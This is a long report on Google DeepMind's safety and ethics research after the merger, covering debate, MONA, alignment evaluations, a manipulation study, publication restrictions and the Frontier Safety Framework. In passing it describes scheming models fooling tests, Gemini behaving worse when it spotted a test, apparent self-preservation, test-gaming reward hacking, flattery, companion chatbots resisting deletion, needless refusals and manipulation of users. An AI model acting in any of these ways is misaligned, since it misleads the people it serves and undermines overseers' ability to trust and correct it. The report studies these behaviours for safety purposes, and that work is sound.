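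Shah advised outside researchers to treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile toward their proposals. He said the companies do care, noting that DeepMind had funded an AGI safety team without being forced to. But developers are busy and can make only a few safety changes at a time, so researchers should tell them exactly what to do and show that it will not harm anything else they care about. A critic could reply that this limit depends partly on choices that companies such as Google make, including how many people they assign to safety changes and how long they are willing to delay a model.

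The difficulty of implementation has changed who the team wants to hire. Shah said that over the past year or two the team had increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" rather than people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. He said software engineering had become more important relative to machine-learning research, although he still valued research judgment.

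Engineers who are good at adding a monitor to Gemini may not be the people to invent a new way of supervising superintelligence. A team made up mostly of such engineers would find it harder to change course again, so its makeup could affect its direction for longer than any single project. Shah's view that the ideas already exist is most plausible for the next few models. It is less convincing for much more capable ones, since he and Farquhar say that tests which would catch a deceptive model seem very difficult to build.

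### Research without a product use

The team still does long-term research. Most of the people working on amplified oversight still study debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, although Shah and Farquhar say the group has yet to publish its recent experiments. Some of the results by 2024 were discouraging. In one set of experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and the judge did much worse than when it could see the information itself. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, weak judges were no more accurate with a debate than without one. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and blamed the AI judges, so they planned to train better ones.

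The researchers have also continued to work on a theoretical problem in debate called obfuscated arguments, although a team interested only in helping Gemini would probably have dropped debate at that point. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones and hide a mistake among them. The honest debater may be sure that the argument is wrong but unable to find the faulty step. In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, one system breaks up the question and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. If the first system is dishonest, it then has to say which estimate is unreasonable, and it can't because it has made its own argument too confusing.

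Another method, MONA, is meant to prevent cheating that a supervisor would not notice. Ordinary training might reward an AI agent for writing easy tests and then producing a program that passes them. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends on whether a supervisor expects them to be useful, not on whether the program later passes them. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only those whose benefits the supervisor can recognize in advance.

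The theory of agency has even less to do with chatbots. *General agents contain world models*, by researchers from the team, proves that an agent that can competently pursue a wide range of goals must have learned a model of how its actions affect the world, and shows how to recover this model from the agent's behavior. Roughly, if an agent reliably picks the better of two plans for many different goals, its choices reveal what it expects each plan to do. The researchers hope to use such results to infer a system's beliefs and goals by experiment, which would be useful if nobody could read its chain of thought.

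These projects survived, which is good evidence that the move toward Gemini did not eliminate research on harder problems. It is weaker evidence about how much of that research the team does, because a project could stay on the agenda while losing most of its staff. Google DeepMind has not published how it divides researchers or computing power among the seven areas.

The clearest sign of a conflict is in the team's work on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model tends to behave badly. Shah and Farquhar say that these projects are usually either important or tractable, "but not both". Automated audits of current models are practical, but it is unclear whether they matter for existential risk. The team does not know how to build tests that a deceptive model could not fool, though such tests would be hugely important.

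The team has settled for tests that might catch a less competent scheming model. Some use real situations from Gemini's deployment in which a model could sabotage its user's work, so that the model is less likely to realize it is being tested. When Gemini did recognize a test, it sometimes behaved worse, apparently because it thought the researchers were measuring its skill at strategy. The team also investigated behavior that looked like self-preservation and found that ambiguous instructions explained it.

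The team may also be able to support speculative research without doing it all itself. Its members advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in the two years to July 2026. Universities and nonprofits can do theory and small experiments, but only people inside Google can fine-tune an unreleased Gemini model. That is a reasonable argument for specializing in Gemini, if someone else funds the harder and less immediately useful research.

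## What became of the ethics research

The ethics researchers also shifted their work toward Gemini after the merger, mainly by turning their ideas about social harm into tests for it. Many of them had worked at DeepMind before 2023. Laura Weidinger, who led the 2021 survey of language-model harms, also helped lead the two main studies on testing for them. Iason Gabriel, who taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford before joining the company, kept writing about whose values AI should follow.

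### Testing for harm beyond the model

Six months after the merger, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argued in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that developers mostly tested models in isolation, which could not show whether a model was safe. They borrowed the argument from safety engineering, where checking each part of a machine separately works well enough in a closed industrial process but misses failures that come from the way people and software interact.

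"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, proposed testing at three levels: the model, the people who use it, and society. For misinformation, testers would first count the model's factual errors. They would then study whether users believe the errors, which may depend on whether an app clearly labels AI-generated text. Finally, they would look for effects on public trust in the news, which depend partly on whether a country has institutions that check facts. Results can differ between levels, since a more accurate model could do more harm than an error-prone one that nobody trusts if people stop checking its answers.

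Weidinger and colleagues also collected the existing safety tests and found three main gaps, one of which was a shortage of tests for images, sound and video. They proposed an agenda but reported no new measurements of Google's models. Following the agenda would also be expensive. A developer can run an automated test of a model every day, but a study of users requires recruiting people, and some effects on society may appear only after release. A company in a hurry will be tempted to run the automated tests and postpone the other work.

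Google DeepMind's safety staff took up some of these ideas. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes a testing process guided by two internal councils and informed by research on foreseeing and measuring harm. It cites Weidinger and colleagues on how many tests cover only text, and acknowledges that more testing is needed in languages other than English.

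### Whose interests an assistant serves

Gabriel's largest project after the merger was *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), written with Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and many others. It covers AI agents that act for a user, for example by managing a calendar or doing research. In a Google Workspace interview, *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants* (2025), Gabriel said the work had taken almost two years, so it must have begun in about mid-2022, before both the merger and ChatGPT. Google therefore did not set the topic in response to either.

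Gabriel and the other researchers had realized that developers could build agents on top of language models, and they wondered what would happen if there were a million or a billion of them. They asked economists, sociologists, computer scientists and others how their fields would change. Privacy researchers, for instance, had to consider what privacy would mean when assistants negotiate with one another on people's behalf.

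The report treats alignment as a balance among the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unfairly favors one of them at another's expense. For example, an assistant planning someone's weekend away might recommend a worse hotel because that hotel pays the developer, which favors the developer over the user. It might reserve a table at every good restaurant in town in case the user wants one, which favors the user over everyone else. Or it might refuse a harmless request that other people find distasteful, which favors society over the user.

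This improves on defining alignment as doing what developers and users intend, because developers and users often want different things. It also allows that Google may be the party in the wrong. But somebody still has to decide what counts as unfair, and in practice the company that trains the assistant makes most of those decisions.

Before the merger, Gabriel (2020) had argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that philosophers should look for principles for AI that people with very different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality. Gabriel (2025) developed this idea in *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on joint work with Keeling. They argued that two popular goals for AI, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", were too incomplete to guide a system that many different people use and lacked the right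 kind of justification. They proposed that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes.

A fair process would be a good answer to the worry about Google judging its own case if it had some power over Google. Lange (2026) proposes a stricter approach in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, arguing that developers of assistants owe users the kind of duties the law imposes on trustees: loyalty, care, good faith and candor. On this view, developers cannot treat their own interests as just one more item to balance. Secretly steering a user toward a hotel that pays the developer would be wrong even if the user enjoyed the stay, because the duties apply whether or not the user is harmed. They offer less guidance on harm to other people, though, and Lange presents them as an addition to other approaches.

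### Flattery and attachment

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) examined how chatbots may exploit people's need for company and approval. Gabriel was the only author from Google DeepMind. The other four came from Oxford, Britain's AI Safety Institute and two other organizations.

Their central idea is "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to get a short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Flattery is the simplest example, since it can earn a model high ratings from users. The reward might also be longer conversations or more personal information. This can happen without anyone intending it, which makes it hard to notice.

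The problem is more serious than occasional flattery. Training on human feedback usually assumes that people's preferences are fixed, but a chatbot that somebody talks to every day may change what that person wants. Its ratings could then rise because it has made the user easier to please. Kirk and colleagues ask, for example, whether a chatbot should give people what they want now or challenge them for their later benefit, and how to keep it from replacing human friends.

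The paper's argument is conceptual and includes no experiments. Most of the available research covered single conversations, although attachment develops over weeks or months. The paper's examples came mainly from companion apps such as Replika, whose chatbots had tried to talk users out of deleting the app. It did not examine how Google trains Gemini.

Gabriel was more positive about companions in the Google Workspace interview, citing evidence that they can improve people's well-being and help them practice for conversations with other people. He wanted assistants to push back sometimes and to respect users' autonomy. He also said they should not pretend to be human, which had been one of Sparrow's rules.

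### The harmful manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most substantial experiment on these questions since the merger. The experiment tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could change what people believe and do. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exaggerating a danger, as opposed to persuasion with facts and sound arguments.

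The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each covered public policy, investing or health. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much they supported letting the police use live facial recognition. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly told to argue for one side. They told some versions to use manipulative tactics and others not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

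Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it. They could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake money on an investment plan, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the groups, funds and supplements were fictional.

The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side changed sides. The percentages follow from the study's published counts.

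| Topic | Read cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which can sound larger than they are. In the investing study, 327 people changed sides after talking to the manipulative version and 175 did not. Among those who read cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not. The odds ratio is

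(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) ≈ 3.4.

The share of people who changed sides rose from 35% to 65%. That is less than double, not 3.4 times as many, but it is still a very large effect for one short conversation.

People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the investing study, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative version staked bonus money on their plan, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Donations to campaign groups rose from 12% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. The health conversations had no clear effect on what people did.

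The researchers also used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in Gemini's replies about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions changed people's minds at almost the same rate. Gemini's ordinary arguments probably caused most of these changes, and the extra manipulation added little.

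Some tactics may have backfired. People tended to move less toward Gemini's position in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that included attacks on other groups or doubts about other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. They also revised this part of the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

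The experiment's main weakness is that it compares a conversation with a set of cards. In a conversation, Gemini can answer questions and explain confusing details, so some people who changed their investments may simply have understood the choice better. A third version of Gemini, with no side to argue, would have helped to separate persuasion from better understanding. The cards also differed between topics. Those in the health study imitated customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why Gemini did worse there.

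The 8.8% figure does not show how often Gemini manipulates people in everyday use, because even the version of Gemini behind it had a hidden goal. The study is better evidence of what a dishonest business or political campaign could do with Gemini. It also shows why Google should test in more than one country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States.

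This experiment puts the 2023 proposal into practice at the level of the user, but it leaves out the situations that most worried Kirk and colleagues. Akbulut and colleagues studied single conversations rather than long relationships, and they list companionship, romance and mental health as subjects for later research.

### Bias, jobs and the environment

Ethics researchers were studying bias, jobs and energy use well before the merger, and Google DeepMind has continued to publish on these subjects, though unevenly.

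Research on bias continues mostly as one check within broader safety tests. Weidinger and colleagues recommended that developers measure harmful stereotypes and poor performance in some languages, among other things. They also warned that filters meant to block toxic language can disproportionately remove material from some groups. None of the large projects described above focuses mainly on bias.

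Research on jobs has moved toward the effects of much more powerful AI. The DeepMind Institute, a new outlet for essays on AGI, published *Economic policy for AGI*, in which Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for managing economic disruption. How to manage that disruption is a serious question, but it is different from asking how AI companies treat the people who label their training data, or which workers' jobs a current product threatens.

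The ethicists seem to have given environmental impact the least attention. Weidinger and colleagues listed a model's energy use as something to measure but did not measure it. Google has separately published its engineers' estimate of the energy used by a typical text prompt to Gemini.

Newer questions concern agents, AGI and machine minds. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, another of the institute's essays, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of many agents instead of a single mind. In 2026 Google DeepMind also hired Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who studies machine consciousness. In *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious*, Faisal (2026) called him the laboratory's first in-house philosopher, overlooking Gabriel.

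A laboratory that expects AGI soon has good reason to study it. A company is also more comfortable employing people who think about a future society than people who investigate the harms of its current products. Both reasons could apply, and a list of publications cannot show which mattered more.

### How much influence the ethicists have

The best evidence that ethics research now affects Gemini is the manipulation study. Google included the study's first results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card and in a report under the Frontier Safety Framework in November 2025, about four months before the full paper. The study grew out of a 2024 classification of manipulative tactics by ethicists and alignment researchers, including Tom Everitt, who had helped write DeepMind's 2018 plan for reward modeling. The ethicists now help test a model behind products with hundreds of millions of users, whereas before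 the merger they worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind never released widely.

There is much less evidence that the ethicists' work has changed how Google trains Gemini. Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's behavior but reported no resulting change to its training. Kirk and colleagues offered a theory of flattery but no method for reducing it in Gemini. The ethicists may well have advised Gemini's developers in private, but their papers document no case where this advice changed the model.

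A more pessimistic view is that the ethicists refine products whose direction they cannot affect. Jennifer Prendki, who used to lead the team that prepared training data for Gemini, told The Transmitter (2025) that ethicists should be making decisions in AI, but that at the laboratory she was surrounded by computer scientists and she herself decided which data belonged in the models. This is one former manager's account and concerns only data, but it suggests that the ethicists lacked authority over one of the most important parts of training.

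The work on assistants fits this view too. Gabriel said the aim was to work out what would come after language models and then "reason backwards to make good decisions in the present moment". That is useful preparation for a product that somebody will build anyway. Google went on to build agents, and its Workspace team listed several of them when introducing the interview with Gabriel. An ethicist can make such an assistant more honest without having a say in whether Google gives it access to a person's email.

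Public evidence suggests that the ethicists have gained influence over how Google tests its models but have little over what it builds or whom it sells to. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons while Gabriel and his colleagues were publishing on fair principles. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes failing to stop a Pentagon deal from inside the laboratory. The ethicists' influence on testing may now be weaker, because in September 2026 Google moved the responsibility team, which included people who studied chatbots' psychological effects, out of the laboratory.

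## What is published and what is held back

Outsiders know about Google DeepMind's safety research mainly from what its researchers publish, and they can't copy or check work they haven't seen. Since the merger, the laboratory's researchers have found it harder to publish, at least when a paper could help a competitor. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this has held back safety research, because safety papers still appear regularly and they can't see the unpublished ones.

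### From draft to publication

Google DeepMind does not seem to have published its rules for approving papers, but press reports and a former researcher have described parts of them. Researchers need permission from several colleagues before posting a paper online or submitting it to a conference. Those colleagues can ask for changes, delay the paper, or refuse permission.

Both laboratories reviewed papers before the merger. DeepMind's internal committee looked at papers every two weeks, and Google's managers told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on language models in 2020. That year Google also introduced a review for "sensitive topics". According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as recognizing faces or emotions, or sorting people by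 race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light.

This rule applied before a project began, so it could prevent a paper from being written. It mainly affected ethics research, since Reuters reported that bias in Google's own services was one of the sensitive topics. Researchers studying how a program learns the wrong goal in a simulated world would have had little reason to consult a lawyer. It is unclear whether the rule covered DeepMind, which ran its own reviews at the time.

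Readers cannot see most of what happens in a review. A paper whose conclusion lawyers have softened looks much like any other, and a researcher who expects a refusal may choose another subject without telling anyone.

### Products before papers

In 2023 the Washington Post reported that Google would let its AI researchers publish findings only after it had a chance to use them in products. The Post dated the announcement to February, two months before the merger. Google was partly worried that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, and also wanted to turn papers into products faster, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relayed the Post's account. Fox Business asked Google for comment but printed no reply.

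The account mentions no exemption for safety papers, and the rule could affect them in different ways. A method for detecting cyberattacks is clearly useful in a product, so Google could hold the paper back until its engineers had built the detector. When the 2026 paper on probes for Gemini came out, its findings had already informed the probes in Google's public models, which fits this pattern but doesn't show that anyone delayed the paper. Google would have no product to build before publishing a proof about debates between idealized AI systems. Reviewers might approve such a paper immediately, or they might see little reason to spend time on it.

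The AGI Safety and Alignment Team continued to publish, including papers on interpretability and debate. It also published a large set of tests for dangerous capabilities, along with the results for Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2. In 2024 Shah and colleagues wrote that they took pride in "setting the bar on transparency" about such tests. But in spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

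### The six-month embargo

The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had much tighter rules for publishing research. Its sources were seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's lead in AI. Researchers needed several approvals to publish, and papers the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one current researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper for general use today.

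Some papers could not be published at all, such as those containing sensitive information about the Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Such information is an ordinary trade secret. But the scientists also said that the laboratory had held back research showing Google's models performing worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

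In the first of these last two cases, Google was more likely protecting its reputation than its trade secrets, since a competitor can copy little from a paper showing that Gemini is bad at something. In the second, it more likely wanted to avoid a public fight with OpenAI. Both situations could easily arise in safety research. If a Google DeepMind researcher finds a way to make ChatGPT reveal private data, telling OpenAI would help its users, and other companies may have the same flaw.

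According to the blog post *Shifting Tides*, Google DeepMind replied that it was committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the laboratory told the Financial Times that it does not block papers on security vulnerabilities, but publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw. That would partly exempt one kind of safety paper, but not papers on alignment or ethics. This account contradicts what at least one of the newspaper's other sources said about a paper on ChatGPT.

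Later publications suggest that Google DeepMind has no general ban on publishing bad news about Gemini. Its safety researchers have published the weaknesses of their own probes and described undesirable traits that Gemini had and other models lacked. The scientists had said that the laboratory suppressed this kind of unflattering comparison. Safety researchers may have an easier time publishing than others, the laboratory may have relaxed its restrictions after the criticism, or these papers may have got through while others did not.

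For safety research, delays may matter more than the number of refusals. Google DeepMind's studies of how fine-tuning affects Gemini's behavior apply to particular versions of the model, and after six months other developers may be training quite different models. Some delays are justified. Google's security researchers, for instance, normally give other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it in public. That delay allows time for a fix, whereas a "strategic" embargo protects Google even when publication would endanger nobody.

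Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for scientists, told The Next Web that the new rules marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that Google DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold so readily. Research on how language models behave is a better test of the rules' effect, because it is much closer to the product that Google wants to protect. AlphaFold was never a rival to ChatGPT, and Google could still decide that giving away a tool for biologists was good publicity.

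### Why Nicholas Carlini left

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had worked on extracting private data from GPT-2, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. He had joined Google Brain in 2018, when he considered it by far the best place to do open research. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that Brain had since merged into DeepMind, and that he no longer believed DeepMind's leadership supported the security and privacy research he wanted to do.

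Carlini believes that research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and not much time. He also thinks scientific papers should be written for scientists, "without the puff of a PR release" or the careful hedging of a legal document. The laboratory's leaders did not share these beliefs, he wrote, and over several years it had become considerably harder to get a paper approved. He had published only because he was willing to force his way through, "regardless of what the rules say".

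Carlini's account is better evidence than the anonymous ones in one respect, because he put his name to it and would have damaged his reputation by inventing it. It also directly concerns safety research, if that includes security and privacy. But he kept his specific complaints inside Google, so outsiders can't tell whether managers had refused his papers, delayed them or asked for gentler wording, and Google had no specific allegation to answer in public.

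Carlini's post reads as fair to his old employer, even though he was joining a competitor. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers, called the problem "mildly annoying", and said that he did not completely trust Anthropic either. He admitted that Anthropic had given him assurances about his research that another new employee might not get. Less well-known researchers at Google DeepMind may similarly have found it harder than he did to get a paper approved.

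Carlini thought Anthropic had chosen the right rule. It keeps its methods for training better models and designing products secret, but publishes its safety research because it treats safety as something every company needs. This rule is hard to apply when a paper fits both categories. Learning from human preferences began as safety research and turned out to make chatbots far more useful, so a company that had kept it secret would have gained a commercial advantage. Someone at Google DeepMind has to classify each paper, and a manager worried about OpenAI will probably classify more of them as strategic than Carlini would.

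Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that research on defending models against attacks can help the attackers. If Google explained exactly how its filters recognize a request for help with a weapon, someone could rewrite the request to avoid them. Carlini would presumably answer that attackers find many flaws anyway, and that no single company can find all the defenses. His argument is stronger for weaknesses that affect every laboratory's models than for the settings of one company's filter.

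Carlini, who came from Brain, blamed DeepMind's leaders, whereas observers in 2023 had worried mostly about what Google would do to DeepMind's safety researchers. But Google was tightening its own rules at about the same time, and Carlini did not say how much of the change came after April 2023.

### Counting safety papers

If the new rules had stopped a lot of research, DeepMind would probably have published fewer papers. It started from a high base, producing 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted. Two research groups have since counted safety papers by the leading AI companies, using very different definitions.

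Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included technical research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. Each paper also had to be on one of the companies' websites or have a first author who worked at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and put each into a single category. About 39% were on improving human feedback, 24% on mechanistic interpretability, 13% on making models robust to unusual inputs and 11% on safety evaluations. No other category had more than 4%.

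These percentages combine the three companies, and Google DeepMind's own mix differed in at least one area. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of the interpretability papers to Anthropic, which leaves five or seven for Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, depending on which of their two totals for that category is right.

The second study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), came from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit. It covered January 2020 to March 2025 and added Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. The researchers collected papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They then used keywords and a language model to pick out those about safety or reliability, including privacy, bias and testing models for flaws. This gave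 1,178 papers, 383 of them from companies.

Strauss and colleagues divided credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors. By this count, Google and DeepMind together produced 969 papers on generative AI of all kinds, or 63% of the five companies' total. They also published more safety papers than any of the universities. The companies' safety research was mostly about alignment and testing, and Google DeepMind also did a noticeable amount on privacy and security.

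| Count | Period | What qualifies | Which Google researchers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | Technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse | DeepMind, plus Brain's staff from April 2023 | 80, from three companies |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | Work on the safety or reliability of generative AI | Google and DeepMind throughout | 383, from five companies |

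Strauss and colleagues found that few company papers dealt with harm from products already in use. Only about 4% covered high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and none covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. They concluded that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias. This conclusion is too strong for Google DeepMind, given its long report on AI assistants and its work on testing for social harms, which Strauss and colleagues mention as an exception. But little of the laboratory's recent large-scale ethics research has focused on bias, which is consistent with their finding.

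### Did output fall after the merger?

Strauss and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, the largest drop of any institution they studied, excluding Meta. They suggest the causes were deliberate secrecy and the laboratory's shift from pure research to building Gemini.

This is weaker evidence for what the scientists told the Financial Times than it seems, because the fall was in all papers on generative AI, and safety papers could have fallen more, less or not at all. Publication also declined notably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have no chatbot to protect, which suggests that something else contributed, such as a change in fashion or a database that had not yet added recent papers. Google DeepMind's fall was steeper than theirs, and secrecy and product work may explain the difference.

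No published count reliably compares safety papers before and after April 2023, partly because Brain's authors joined the laboratory. If DeepMind and Brain each published ten safety papers a year, Delaney and colleagues would count ten a year before the merger and 20 a year after it, even if nobody wrote more. Strauss and colleagues avoid this jump by combining Google and DeepMind from the start, but their total can't be used to track DeepMind's own researchers. It also includes people at Google who never joined the merged laboratory.

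Joint papers cause another problem. If a paper has one author from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and two from Stanford, giving every institution full credit makes it count as three papers in the combined total. Crediting only the first author's employer gives Google DeepMind either one paper or none, and dividing credit equally among authors gives it a quarter of one. In practice, a count of every paper with a Google DeepMind author can be more than twice as high as a count of those the laboratory led. Dividing the credit reduces the companies' 383 safety papers in the second study to 255.

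The definition of safety research affects these counts even more. Jeff Dean told Reuters in 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers in the previous year on developing AI responsibly. That is more than twice what Delaney and colleagues found at three companies in two and a half years. Both figures could be right, because Dean's included subjects such as fairness that the later count left out. The second study's first search would usually miss research on simulated agents, because such research need not mention language models. So when DeepMind's safety researchers moved from simulated worlds to language models, their count in that study would have risen even if they published at the same rate.

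Counts can also miss papers that fit their own definitions. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on risks from interactions between AI systems, but they acknowledge that DeepMind had a team working on the subject and had published relevant research. One paper, *Melting Pot 2.0*, was hard to find because its title contains none of their search terms. The first version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* included only 61 papers because an error in their code had left some out, and IAPS's page for it still gives that number. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who knew the field said the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. A co-author replied that the file the commenter had checked did not contain the final categories, but this would not explain missing papers.

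Shah and colleagues' 2024 summary helps explain how the estimates could differ so much. It lists five interpretability papers from the laboratory since the start of 2023, along with several blog posts on smaller results. It also says that Neel Nanda, a researcher on the team, had supervised more than ten papers through MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. A tally could reasonably include all of this work or only the laboratory's five papers.

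A more recent count, *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, collects 233 papers from Google DeepMind's website and uses a Gemini model to classify them by title. The website's index starts in 2023, so the count cannot show what DeepMind published before the merger. The count also compares those papers with 59 blog posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic, though a short post may represent much less or much more work than a paper.

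Even a perfect count of papers would not have revealed Carlini's problem. He wrote that to outsiders he might seem to have been "publishing just fine". A paper counts the same whether a researcher published it freely, spent months getting it approved, or removed its most interesting result.

### What the safety team keeps inside

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team has been fairly open about what it has not published. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team's recent work on debate "has not been published yet" and pointed readers to a talk for a sense of the approach. They also said that most of the team's work on mitigations, the protections Google adds when a model has dangerous capabilities, remains unpublished; the probes paper is an exception.

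Google has a straightforward reason to keep many of the mitigations secret, since a detailed description would help people get around them. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether they work. Independent testers can try to break Gemini's defenses, but when an attack fails, they cannot tell whether the defense is strong or the attack was weak.

It is harder to make the same case for the debate experiments. Knowing how to run a debate between AI systems would not help someone make a weapon. The method could have commercial value if it improves training, but in 2024 Delaney and colleagues considered it too undeveloped to be useful in products. The word "yet" suggests that the researchers intend to publish. They may not have finished, or the results may be disappointing, as some of their earlier ones were. Shah and Farquhar did not say whether anyone had blocked publication.

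The team's shift toward getting safety measures into Gemini may also have reduced the number of papers it publishes, without any new rule against publishing. An engineer who spends six months adding a monitor to Google's internal AI agents may do more for safety than one who writes two papers, but a count of publications would include only the papers. Much of the team's work on the Frontier Safety Framework appears in reports on particular models, which are not research papers.

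The team shares some of its knowledge by helping outsiders publish. Its members advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in the two years to July 2026, or nearly one per person per year if the team still had about 40 people, as it did in 2024. The results are available to everyone, and some of the work comes from students, who gain experience and may later join a lab.

Advising outsiders only partly replaces publishing the team's own research, because outsiders cannot inspect the monitors inside Google. The public *GDM AI Control Roadmap* does describe the team's general plans for controlling AI agents. Other companies could copy these plans, but they would also need to know which of the monitors had worked.

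## How safety findings affect the release of Gemini models

Google tests each new flagship Gemini model under its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules it first published in May 2024 and has revised three times. The rules cover only extreme harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Google handles more ordinary problems under other policies.

### From test to release

Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to assess a new frontier model before first releasing it outside Google. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the original. Google can skip the assessment for small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers accept the risk.

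Google tests for four kinds of danger. Three involve people misusing a model to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, or manipulate others on a large scale. The fourth combines the related risks that a model might greatly speed up AI research and that it might act against its developers' wishes.

For each danger, Google defines at least one critical capability level, which is the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to severe harm. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, because a model might otherwise cross it between tests. Since April 2026, Google has also used lower "tracked" levels for some dangers, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

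| Test result | What Google has to do |
|---|---|
| No tracked or critical level reached | Nothing more; the risk counts as acceptable |
| Alert threshold reached | Study how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response |
| Tracked level reached | Judge whether protections have made the remaining risk acceptable |
| Critical level reached | The same, with a written safety case and stronger security recommended |

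A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that Google's protections have made a severe risk acceptable. The protections might include training the model to refuse requests, monitoring how people use it and checking users' identities. Security matters because someone who stole the model's weights could remove its refusals. Google may respond to an alert just by moving the alert threshold, if its experts think the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the threshold was too low, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by changing what would trigger the next one.

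None of these results automatically delays a release. Google has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it has not set a numerical limit for that risk. It can consider how well its protections work, how many people will use the model, and what competitors have already released. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker protections, Google may conclude that releasing Gemini adds little risk.

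That reasoning is often correct for a single release, since an attacker who can already use the rival model gains little from Gemini. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. Google partly acknowledges the problem, writing that some protections are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them.

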